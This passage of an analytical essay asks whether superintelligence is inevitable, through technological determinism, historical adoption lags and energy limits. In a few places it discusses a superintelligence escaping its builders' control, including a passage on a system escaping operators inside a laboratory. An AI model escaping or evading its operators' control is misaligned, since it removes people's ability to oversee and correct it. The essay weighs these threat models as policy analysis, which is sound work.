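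The selection argument also may not apply to superintelligence, because selection favours technologies that benefit their adopters, and superintelligence might not. If the control claim is right and the builder loses control along with everyone else, a state that abstains is at no disadvantage. Competition can still push a state into building it, but only if its leaders underestimate the danger or expect a rival to build it anyway. Whether two rivals who both understand the danger could still end up building it is a question for the formal models of races.

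In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) applied the argument from competition to machines. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might prove impossible, for instance because the brain might be far more powerful than computer scientists assumed, but he wrote that if it could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that forbidding these advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

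This is a good argument against one country banning the technology alone. Vinge went further and said that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. That conclusion assumes, without argument, that some state or group would break any agreement and have the means to finish the machine unnoticed. The fear he imagined also weakens his case, because a government that is afraid of the machine itself, and not just of a rival owning it, gains little by getting it first.

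Vinge gave a similar reply to people who hoped to build such machines under strict rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He also compared humanity to someone who starts an avalanche and may be able to influence how it falls. By 1993, he seems to have thought that the arrival of such machines was unavoidable, but that how it happened was still partly open.

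### The condition in Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The conjecture sets no date or order for obtaining these capabilities. It also does not require anyone to build a particular machine if another would provide the same capability.

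The condition about effort in Bostrom's conjecture concerns scientific effort in general, so the conjecture implies that humanity could not give up one important capability forever while continuing to pursue the rest of science. If the condition applied to each field separately, the claim would be far weaker, implying little more than that people who keep trying to build superintelligence will succeed if it is possible.

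It might plausibly be right, because research on permitted subjects can make a forbidden step cheaper. Suppose that building a superintelligence costs a trillion dollars today, and that general progress in computing halves the cost every three years. After thirty years, it costs about a billion dollars, so a ban that originally had to restrain a few governments would now have to restrain many companies. The ban would be harder to maintain, but this gives no reason to think that people must stop maintaining it. The condition also allows for a world that restricts the neighbouring research, though such a world would have to give up more.

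In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but so far none that destroys the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesised that if technological development continues, people will eventually obtain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. The hypothesis assumes continued development and does not prove that it must happen. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis has reason to want the power to stop a technology to exist, and reason to worry about who would hold it.

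### The modern version from a company that sells automation

The most confident recent statement of the thesis comes from Barnett and his co-authors, the founders of Mechanize. Their launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, says the company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that will "enable the full automation of the economy". Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and the company would benefit if an engineer with moral doubts came to believe that refusing the work makes no difference. That is a reason to check which parts of the argument the evidence supports, though it does not refute the argument.

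Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, which delay the water without changing where it ends up. Besides simultaneous discovery, they cite similarities between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years yet had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. They infer that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem. The similarities are real but partial, and a society can have an idea for centuries without making much use of it. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but never used wheels for transport, probably in part because they had no draught animals.

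They also deal with two apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal, oil and gas could generate electricity at similar cost. Countries have refrained from cloning people, but a clone would take decades to provide any competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else can provide.

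This is much narrower than the image of the stream suggests, and it also risks becoming impossible to test. Whenever people successfully give something up, a defender can say afterwards that its advantages must have been too slow or too easy to replace. A fair test requires judging the advantages beforehand. For superintelligence, that means judging whether it would serve whoever built it, which proponents of the control claim dispute.

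Most of the failed prohibitions in the essay involve technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchs tried to control printing, Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. These cases show that governments struggle to contain designs that people can copy or smuggle. They are less informative about a machine that nobody has managed to build. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because states had to invest heavily to create them, and Barnett and colleagues rightly note that many countries did so despite international efforts to limit their spread. But most countries have not built nuclear weapons, for reasons that are part of the history of restraint.

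Their one example from AI is GPT-4. Enough computing power to train a model like it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. OpenAI wanted to build the model and no government was trying to stop it, so the short gap shows only how quickly a willing developer can move.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to delay or regulate a technology, which is all that someone who wants another twenty years of safety research needs. They object to delay on different grounds, arguing that full automation would bring cures and abundance that people should want sooner. keller, a self-described technodeterminist, points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that they argue the technological claim at length but give this second claim only a paragraph and a half of possibilities.

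Other critics attack the determinism itself. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still influence which technologies come first, for example by speeding up defensive or helpful ones. This is compatible with much of what Heilbroner wrote, since many inventions have no fixed order. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that it could become one. This objection works against a claim about all future time, but it helps little if superintelligence is a few years away and coordination takes a century to improve. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, accepts that AI systems are gaining abilities much faster than humans but still calls the inevitability of superintelligence false. Evidence of rapid progress mainly supports the capability claim. The journalist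 Garrison Lovely also argued against inevitability in the *Guardian* in 2025.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, traces the long history of predictions of unstoppable progress. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge first declared the singularity inevitable in 1983, based on technological trends, and added the argument from human competitiveness ten years later. Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but the American figure has since passed 90%.

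Fisher and Severini distinguish people who consider a transformation by AI certain from those who consider it likely. They argue that the first group must be sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that past patterns of technical change will persist, and that growth will remain exponential. Economists have found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, which makes at least the last assumption doubtful. These are reasons not to treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled, though they don't show that it is unlikely.

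Fisher and Severini also describe how the belief that superintelligence is inevitable can affect whether it gets built. A company that is sure someone will build it has a strong reason to try to be first. Rivals see the company's investments, conclude that the race is real, and invest too. If superintelligence becomes inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They offer this as an inference and do not measure how much belief contributes. The belief probably contributes something, but companies would have commercial reasons to build more capable models even if nobody had ever mentioned inevitability.

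To examine how the belief enters politics, Leach read through six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and grouped the statements into themes. Inevitability was one of three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush.

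A chairman who says this is partly predicting his own behaviour. If legislators decline to propose a pause because they are sure one will never pass, the prediction comes true untested. But Leach does not show that industry testimony gave the senators the idea, and a study of this kind cannot. Blumenthal may simply have counted the likely votes. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers who had signed a public letter asking for a pause, also spoke at the hearings.

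Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself when it calls AI inevitable and also warns that regulation could stop its development. The two statements are compatible if the witnesses mean that someone will build AI and that American law affects whether Americans do. This is Vinge's argument, and it has the same weakness of assuming that nobody else could agree to comparable limits.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan adds that the people who call superintelligence inevitable often present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. The historian Leo Marx, whom Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*, wrote more generally that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen", and that treating it as an agent relieves citizens of difficult decisions. Marx was right that a machine does not fund its own development, but his criticism does not refute Dafoe's mechanism, because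 competition among people can limit their options even if nobody treats technology as an agent.

### Which versions survive

The claim that technology is built whatever anyone intends is wrong. Heilbroner's sequence holds only in societies that want the technology, Bostrom's conjecture only if scientific effort continues, and Dafoe's selection only where the technology gives an advantage in competition. Even Ellul allowed that people might change course. Several conditional versions of the claim remain credible, and they lead to different expectations about attempts to hold back AI.

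| Version | What would defeat it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Refusal by nearly everyone able to do the work | If one team stops, another soon builds something similar |
| Momentum | Early action, or pressure on several parts of the system at once | The same restriction costs more with every year of investment |
| Competitive selection | Limits that bind every serious rival, or proof that the technology harms its owner | Those who abstain alone lose ground or give in, while shared limits last longer |
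| Completion | Permanent upkeep of a ban | A ban can last for decades but becomes harder to maintain as related research advances |
| Self-fulfilling belief | Credible signs that rivals are willing to stop | Companies and states change their plans when their expectations change, even if the technology does not |

The competitive selection argument is best supported for technologies that already give their owners an advantage. It is less certain for superintelligence, because nobody knows whether the owner would still be in charge. The fixed sequence argument gives good reason to doubt that a single resignation will matter. Completion is a reasonable guess about very long periods, but nobody can test it yet.

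An agreement covering every serious rival would show which of these versions is right better than further argument would. It should relieve much of the pressure to build if that pressure comes mainly from competition and belief. But if Vinge was right about governments in deadly fear, the agreement should fail even when all of them want it to succeed.

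## Social inertia: how slowly societies take up what has been invented

Social inertia, or slowness to change habits, could hold back dangerous machines without any agreement between rivals, even if every company wanted to build them. Whether it does depends on which part is slow: inventing the machines, putting them to use, or adapting laws and customs to them.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922, William Ogburn, who co-wrote the list of simultaneous inventions, used the term "cultural lag" for a delay he saw in many parts of society. Material conditions such as machines and factories change first, and people go on living under rules made for the old conditions until the laws, customs and beliefs suited to the new ones follow, sometimes decades later.

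Ogburn tried to measure one such delay, using industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked by hand, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Nineteenth-century courts accepted several defences that made these suits hard to win. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Meanwhile, railways and factories made accidents common. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the injured had received no compensation, not even for medical expenses.

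The remedy was workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically, without a lawsuit. Ogburn applied an accident rate from 1913 to the 3.5 million American men who worked in industry in 1870, and estimated that about 3,500 of them died in industrial accidents that year. He concluded that the country had come to need compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states did not have them until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

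The end of that period is easy to date, but its start depends on when Ogburn thought the laws should have come. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, though the idea revived briefly when atomic power arrived. The part of a culture that lags also isn't necessarily the part that should change. For example, if a machine maims its users, people could change either the law or the machine.

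Ogburn's case also shows how much the delay can vary. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. The number of American states with such laws in force then rose quickly, from five at the start of 1912 to 42 of the 48 by January 1922.

Slow changes in the law did not hold back machines, which spread throughout the half-century that Ogburn measured. He accepted that a society could adapt before a new machine arrived, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. Deciding not to build superintelligence would be such an early adaptation.

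### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Societies can also be slow to use the machines themselves. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how long electricity took to change manufacturing. Inventors had a practical electric lamp by 1879, and the first central power stations opened in 1881. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The factory share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Factories reached that last figure 45 years after one first used an electric motor, according to Devine (1983).

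A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a section of the existing shafting for a group of machines, which engineers called "group drive". This saved some energy, but the shafts, the belts and the building stayed as they were. If power made up 5% of a factory's costs and electricity halved that, total costs would fall by only 2.5%.

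The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. With no heavy shafts overhead, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through faster, and shut down one department without stopping the whole plant. Most of these savings required a new factory as well as new motors.

Engineers understood this by about 1900, but an owner with a working steam plant had good reason to wait, because scrapping it would have lost money. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, and elsewhere as old buildings wore out. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs site by site, and the price of electricity fell substantially only after about 1914.

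For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. David and Wright add a cause that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms a reason to reorganise. Without higher wages, the forty-year delay might have been longer, so other technologies need not take the same time.

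David wrote about electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990. He thought reorganising around computers could be even harder in one respect than reorganising around electricity. A factory building eventually wears out and has to be replaced, but a firm's records and procedures don't wear out, so nothing forces the firm to redesign them.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

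Electrification is a single case from one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Using data from 1820 to 2003, they found an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years, and a later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies.

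Adoption lags have fallen steeply over time, which these averages don't show. Steamships, motor ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Comin and Hobijn found that lags were, on average, 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. At that rate, a lag of 43 years would disappear for technologies invented a century later. They note that the trend cannot continue forever, but it had lasted for two hundred years and began long before computers.

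The estimates are indirect because Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of its later usage curve. They discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 cases because the method implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. They also studied only technologies that eventually spread, which makes the sample a poor guide to inventions that people might reject.

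A technology can also reach a country without being used heavily there. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* reports that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. For AI, the lag before arrival has nearly disappeared, since anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day a company releases it. Any long delay must come from how slowly people and organisations change their work.

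### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a forecast on this kind of delay. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the term to reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they say tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

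They separate three steps that forecasts often merge: methods, applications and adoption. Each step has its own limits on speed. In slides on the essay, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of an application. Adoption begins with individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and people adapt their habits later.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research into AI methods always brings proportionally more progress. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. High test scores show progress in methods, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone can make a useful product.

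Applications have to be reliable as well as capable. A system that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, will correctly finish a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time. Developers also need real-world experience, which can be slow to gather. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours, but a company testing driverless cars has to expand gradually because a driving error can kill people.

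Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades where errors are dangerous, and they point out that many institutions still make predictions about people using simple statistical methods that are decades old. One example they give of what can go wrong is a hospital tool meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

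Faster research saves little time overall if application and adoption remain slow. If a new method takes three years to develop, an application another three and widespread adoption fifteen, the whole process takes 21 years. Cutting the research to one year reduces that to 19. But this argument applies mainly to how soon inventions are used. The researchers could start on their next method after one year instead of three, without waiting for anyone to adopt the last one.

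The outline of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes clear that they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They do not conclude that it will arrive slowly, so someone who thinks it is possible cannot simply apply their timetable to it.

### Replies to the argument

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which overlaps with an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

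Critics have stronger grounds for objecting to the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to wait for a building to wear out, whereas a software company can send an improved model to every customer overnight. Employees can also use AI before their employer decides anything about it. A capable AI system could even help a firm adopt it, as an electric motor could not, by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, drafting new procedures and answering the staff's questions. If so, adoption would speed up as methods improved, and the limits on the three steps would no longer be independent.

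This reply is more convincing for office work than for hospitals. Doctors would still need trials to find out whether a sepsis tool saves lives, and however capable the software, those trials would have to wait for enough patients to fall ill. Regulators can also keep an approval process slow on purpose.

A review in the legal journal Jotwell observes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A government could therefore accept that AI will spread slowly and still have much to regulate today.

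### How far AI had spread by 2026

About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% did in July 2026, according to a US Census survey cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, that could happen by late 2029. Both projections are rough because they extend a single eight-month change between rounded numbers. Either pace would still be much faster than that of factory electrification, which took about twenty years to go from under 5% to just over half.

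The number of firms using AI does not show how much they use it or what they gain from it. The consulting firm McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This could mean that companies are adding AI to old ways of working, like the factory owners who kept their shafts and belts, or that the agents are not very useful, and these figures do not show which.

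Programming is a better test, because programmers took up AI early and can deliver their product over the internet. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase correspondingly. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, so much of the delay moved to those steps.

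Individuals have adopted AI far more quickly than the businesses in these figures. OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, reports that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. This does not measure economic change, since a weekly user may only ask for a recipe, but it is evidence against the idea that people are generally reluctant to use AI. Adoption has been slow mainly in organisations.

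### Whether slow adoption slows the builders

Slow adoption can hold back the developers of frontier models by limiting their income. They have to pay for computers and staff before they can sell a model, and investors will not cover losses indefinitely. Suppose a company's revenue is four times what it spends on training, but its training costs double every year while its revenue grows by 50%. After five years, training would cost more than the company's entire revenue, and the company would have to find outside money or slow its spending growth.

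However, developers can earn a great deal before every firm reorganises. If 5% of 1.2 billion users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $14.4 billion a year. A developer could also draw on a parent company's profits from other businesses, or on money from a government that wanted the technology for military reasons. Investors may pay for training because they expect large profits later, so a long period of disappointing results in ordinary firms could hurt developers even while their sales were rising. Slow adoption probably affects development late and suddenly, when investors lose patience, and it would slow development more easily than stop it.

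Social inertia slows adoption much less inside an AI laboratory. A company that uses its own model for AI research doesn't have to sell it to outside customers, and its staff already know the tools. This makes recursive self-improvement the hardest case for anyone relying on slow adoption. If METR's visiting researchers were right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, it did so while most American firms were not using AI at all.

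Laboratories do not need hospitals or law firms to adopt AI before they can improve it, but they still face some inertia. Researchers have to choose experiments and check results, and the gap between coding and releases suggests that such work can take up much of the time that AI saves. Laboratories also depend on the outside world for money, chips, electricity and permission to build data centres, which neighbours increasingly oppose.

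Inertia protects better against some dangers than others. People could gradually lose control only if AI systems took over many economic and political roles, which is less likely when organisations are slow to hand those roles over. Inertia gives little protection against a system that escapes its operators' control while still inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a clever system has little power until people give it some. But this holds only if the operators can contain the system, which believers in the control claim doubt.

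### When inertia keeps development going

People who want to stop a technology also have to change habits and institutions, which may change too slowly to stop it. Americans saw decades of injuries and deaths before most states passed compensation laws. Slow adoption of AI may even delay the response, because voters whose jobs have hardly changed have little reason to demand a law while laboratories continue their work.

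LePoire, in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, suggests that this mismatch has been growing. He compares three waves of environmental concern: city sanitation early in the twentieth century, national air and water pollution around 1970, and international problems such as damage to the ozone layer in the 1990s. He writes that over the century such problems arose faster but took longer to resolve. Three waves are too few to establish a trend, and reaching agreements between countries may take longer than building city sewers simply because more parties have to consent.

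Garrett (2014) argues in *Inertia and the growth of civilization* that the world's present consumption depends on everything people have built in the past, so a large fall in global energy use or wealth within a couple of decades is implausible without a severe shock such as a meteorite strike. Even if he is right about these totals, his claim does not apply to every activity that contributes to them. Governments could forbid the training of more capable models while farms, towns and existing software carried on as before.

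A limit on new AI models would be easier to adopt while most firms use AI lightly or not at all, because it would disrupt little of their work. Technological momentum will make the same limit more disruptive as firms reorganise around AI and come to expect better models every year. Current users would also accept a halt to new training more easily than the loss of the models they already have.

The effect of a slow institution also depends on what the law permits by default. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps the medicine off the market. If companies may train a more capable model unless someone forbids it, a slow legislature leaves them free to continue. If a law required permission before each large training run, delays in granting permission would hold development back. But legislators would have to pass that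 law first, and their slowness in doing so would favour the developers.

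## Energy supply: a limit on pace or a ceiling?

Laboratories can avoid much of society's slowness, but they still need electricity to train models. Chalmers counted an energy shortage among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. A shortage would be a ceiling if machines above some level of ability needed more power than anyone could ever supply. If people could supply that power but needed years to do so, the shortage would only limit the pace.

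### Krauss's ten terawatts

Around 2015, the American physicist Lawrence Krauss argued for something close to a ceiling. He claimed that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), which he said was within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He said a brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it, which is about 40 doublings. Krauss thought efficiency doubled every three years, so he expected this to take about 120 years.

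Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that such a calculation can give any answer, depending on how many operations per second you attribute to a brain. Krauss did not give his number, so Sandberg inferred it from the 10 terawatts. He assumed that an average computer operation uses 25 billionths of a joule, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The median of the published estimates he cites is only 10¹⁸.

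Sandberg made a mistake here that favored Krauss. His figure for the average energy per operation assumes that the world's computers drew 2.5 terawatts, roughly the world's entire electricity supply. In an earlier post he had estimated their use at about one petawatt-hour a year, or 0.11 terawatts. With that estimate, an operation takes about one billionth of a joule, and Krauss's 10 terawatts would power about 10²² operations per second, ten thousand times the median estimate for a brain.

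Computers have since come to use far less energy per operation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, could do 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second on about 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. At that efficiency, 10²² operations per second would take 15 gigawatts (GW) instead of 10 terawatts, and the median estimate for a brain would take 1.5 MW, about as much as 1,250 American homes. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement over older computers, because AI chips save energy partly by using less precise numbers. These figures don't show that a machine doing as many operations as a brain would think, but they do show that the power to run one is within reach.

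### The Landauer limit and the 20-watt brain

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the memory could hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 either way, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the erasure must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least the same amount.

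At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Sandberg's post gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which is too low.) Colossus used about 500 million times this minimum for each operation. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, Colossus would still use about 500,000 times the minimum. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, engineers would close the 500,000-fold gap in about 45 years. They could in principle go further with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, although Sandberg points out that correcting errors would still erase some.

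The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit. How close the brain comes to the limit depends on what you count as computing. If each step in a detailed simulation of the electrical activity at every synapse counts as one erasure, the brain is within a factor of about seven of the limit. If each nerve impulse discards just one bit, which is roughly what one simple model of neurons implies, the brain discards about 10¹¹ bits per second, and the minimum power for that is less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg concluded that the brain's energy use can't set a lower bound on the energy machine intelligence needs until we understand how much of the brain's activity thinking requires.

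The human brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently need a power station. This does not prove that engineers can match the brain with chips, or that a superintelligence would use as little power.

We can also infer little from it about how much energy learning takes. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. xAI used about 310,000 megawatt-hours to train its Grok 4 model, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is nearly 90,000 times as much, but the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that gave the brain its ability to learn. A company can also copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every child has to start again. For some tasks, the brain uses more energy than a computer. Sandberg's example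 is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time.

### The ecological objection

A society might run short of energy even if its machines needed little of it. Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, argued that people who forecast an intelligence explosion, such as Ray Kurzweil, greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He thought nobody should count on future AI to solve the ecological crisis, though he did not want computing research to stop. Garrett (2014), in *Energy, innovation, and growth*, found that the world's accumulated wealth had kept a nearly constant ratio to its energy use for almost four decades. He inferred that innovation speeds up when people discover energy reserves faster than they deplete them.

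Both arguments would matter a great deal for a forecast covering centuries of exponential growth. Sandberg agrees that such growth has to end, and calculates that if the world's electricity use kept doubling about every 19 years, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years. But AI used only 0.1 to 0.2% of the world's primary energy in 2025, by Our World in Data's estimate. Its use could grow tenfold and still be no more than about 2% of today's supply. An ecological collapse could stop AI research, but it would have to happen before machines more capable than humans were built, and it would itself be a disaster.

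### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures. It reports annual energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power, which is easier to compare with a power station's output. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt (GW).

| | Electricity in the year | Average power |
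|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | 18 GW |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 945 TWh | 108 GW |
| AI-focused data centres, 2030 (projected) | 465 TWh | 53 GW |

Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 3% in 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and networking, if they all ran at full load. This is higher than 18 GW partly because chips do not all run at full load and many were installed late in the year.

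The projections deserve more suspicion. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used about 5% of it in 2025. Lovins fears that investors are now repeating the mistake and will build far more than anyone needs. In a guide for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. That is nearly twice the average demand the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres worldwide, partly because the IEA expects equipment shortages to hold back construction.

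### Why a data centre has to wait for power

The electricity supply at one place on the grid matters more to a developer than the world's total supply. Data centres use over 20% of the electricity in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia. The economist Jens Förderer points out in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that power plants, transmission lines and substations take years to build, and that clusters of city-sized loads on the same local grid make the problem much harder.

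A developer who wants grid power applies for a connection. The grid operator then studies whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load on the worst day of the year, and what it would have to upgrade. Applications pile up because each study depends on the projects ahead of it, some of which will never be built. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together require 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, so the operator has to plan for more projects than developers are likely to build.

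Equipment is scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report, gives waits of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers could shorten these waits by building more factories, but they are cautious because the boom might end first.

Many American developers try to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas on site. They need spare generators because the load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and some generators will always be out of service. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA calculates that a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it plans to use, so a 1 GW data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Developers also have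 to wait for turbines. They have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW of it.

Local authorities also have to approve the buildings, power lines and generators, and neighbours may object to pollution. Ostrovsky writes that xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines. The turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods spiked after xAI installed them.

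### Whether electricity is the main constraint

Researchers disagree about how much electricity supply holds back AI in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity. Epoch AI disagrees, and a December 2025 essay listed in its *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with demand.

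Epoch's best argument is that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the capital cost of an advanced one at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. An outlay of $45,000 written off over five years comes to $9,000 a year, while running one kilowatt all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $876. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only about 9%. A company that can afford the chips can therefore outbid almost anyone for power, or pay extra for a less convenient source.

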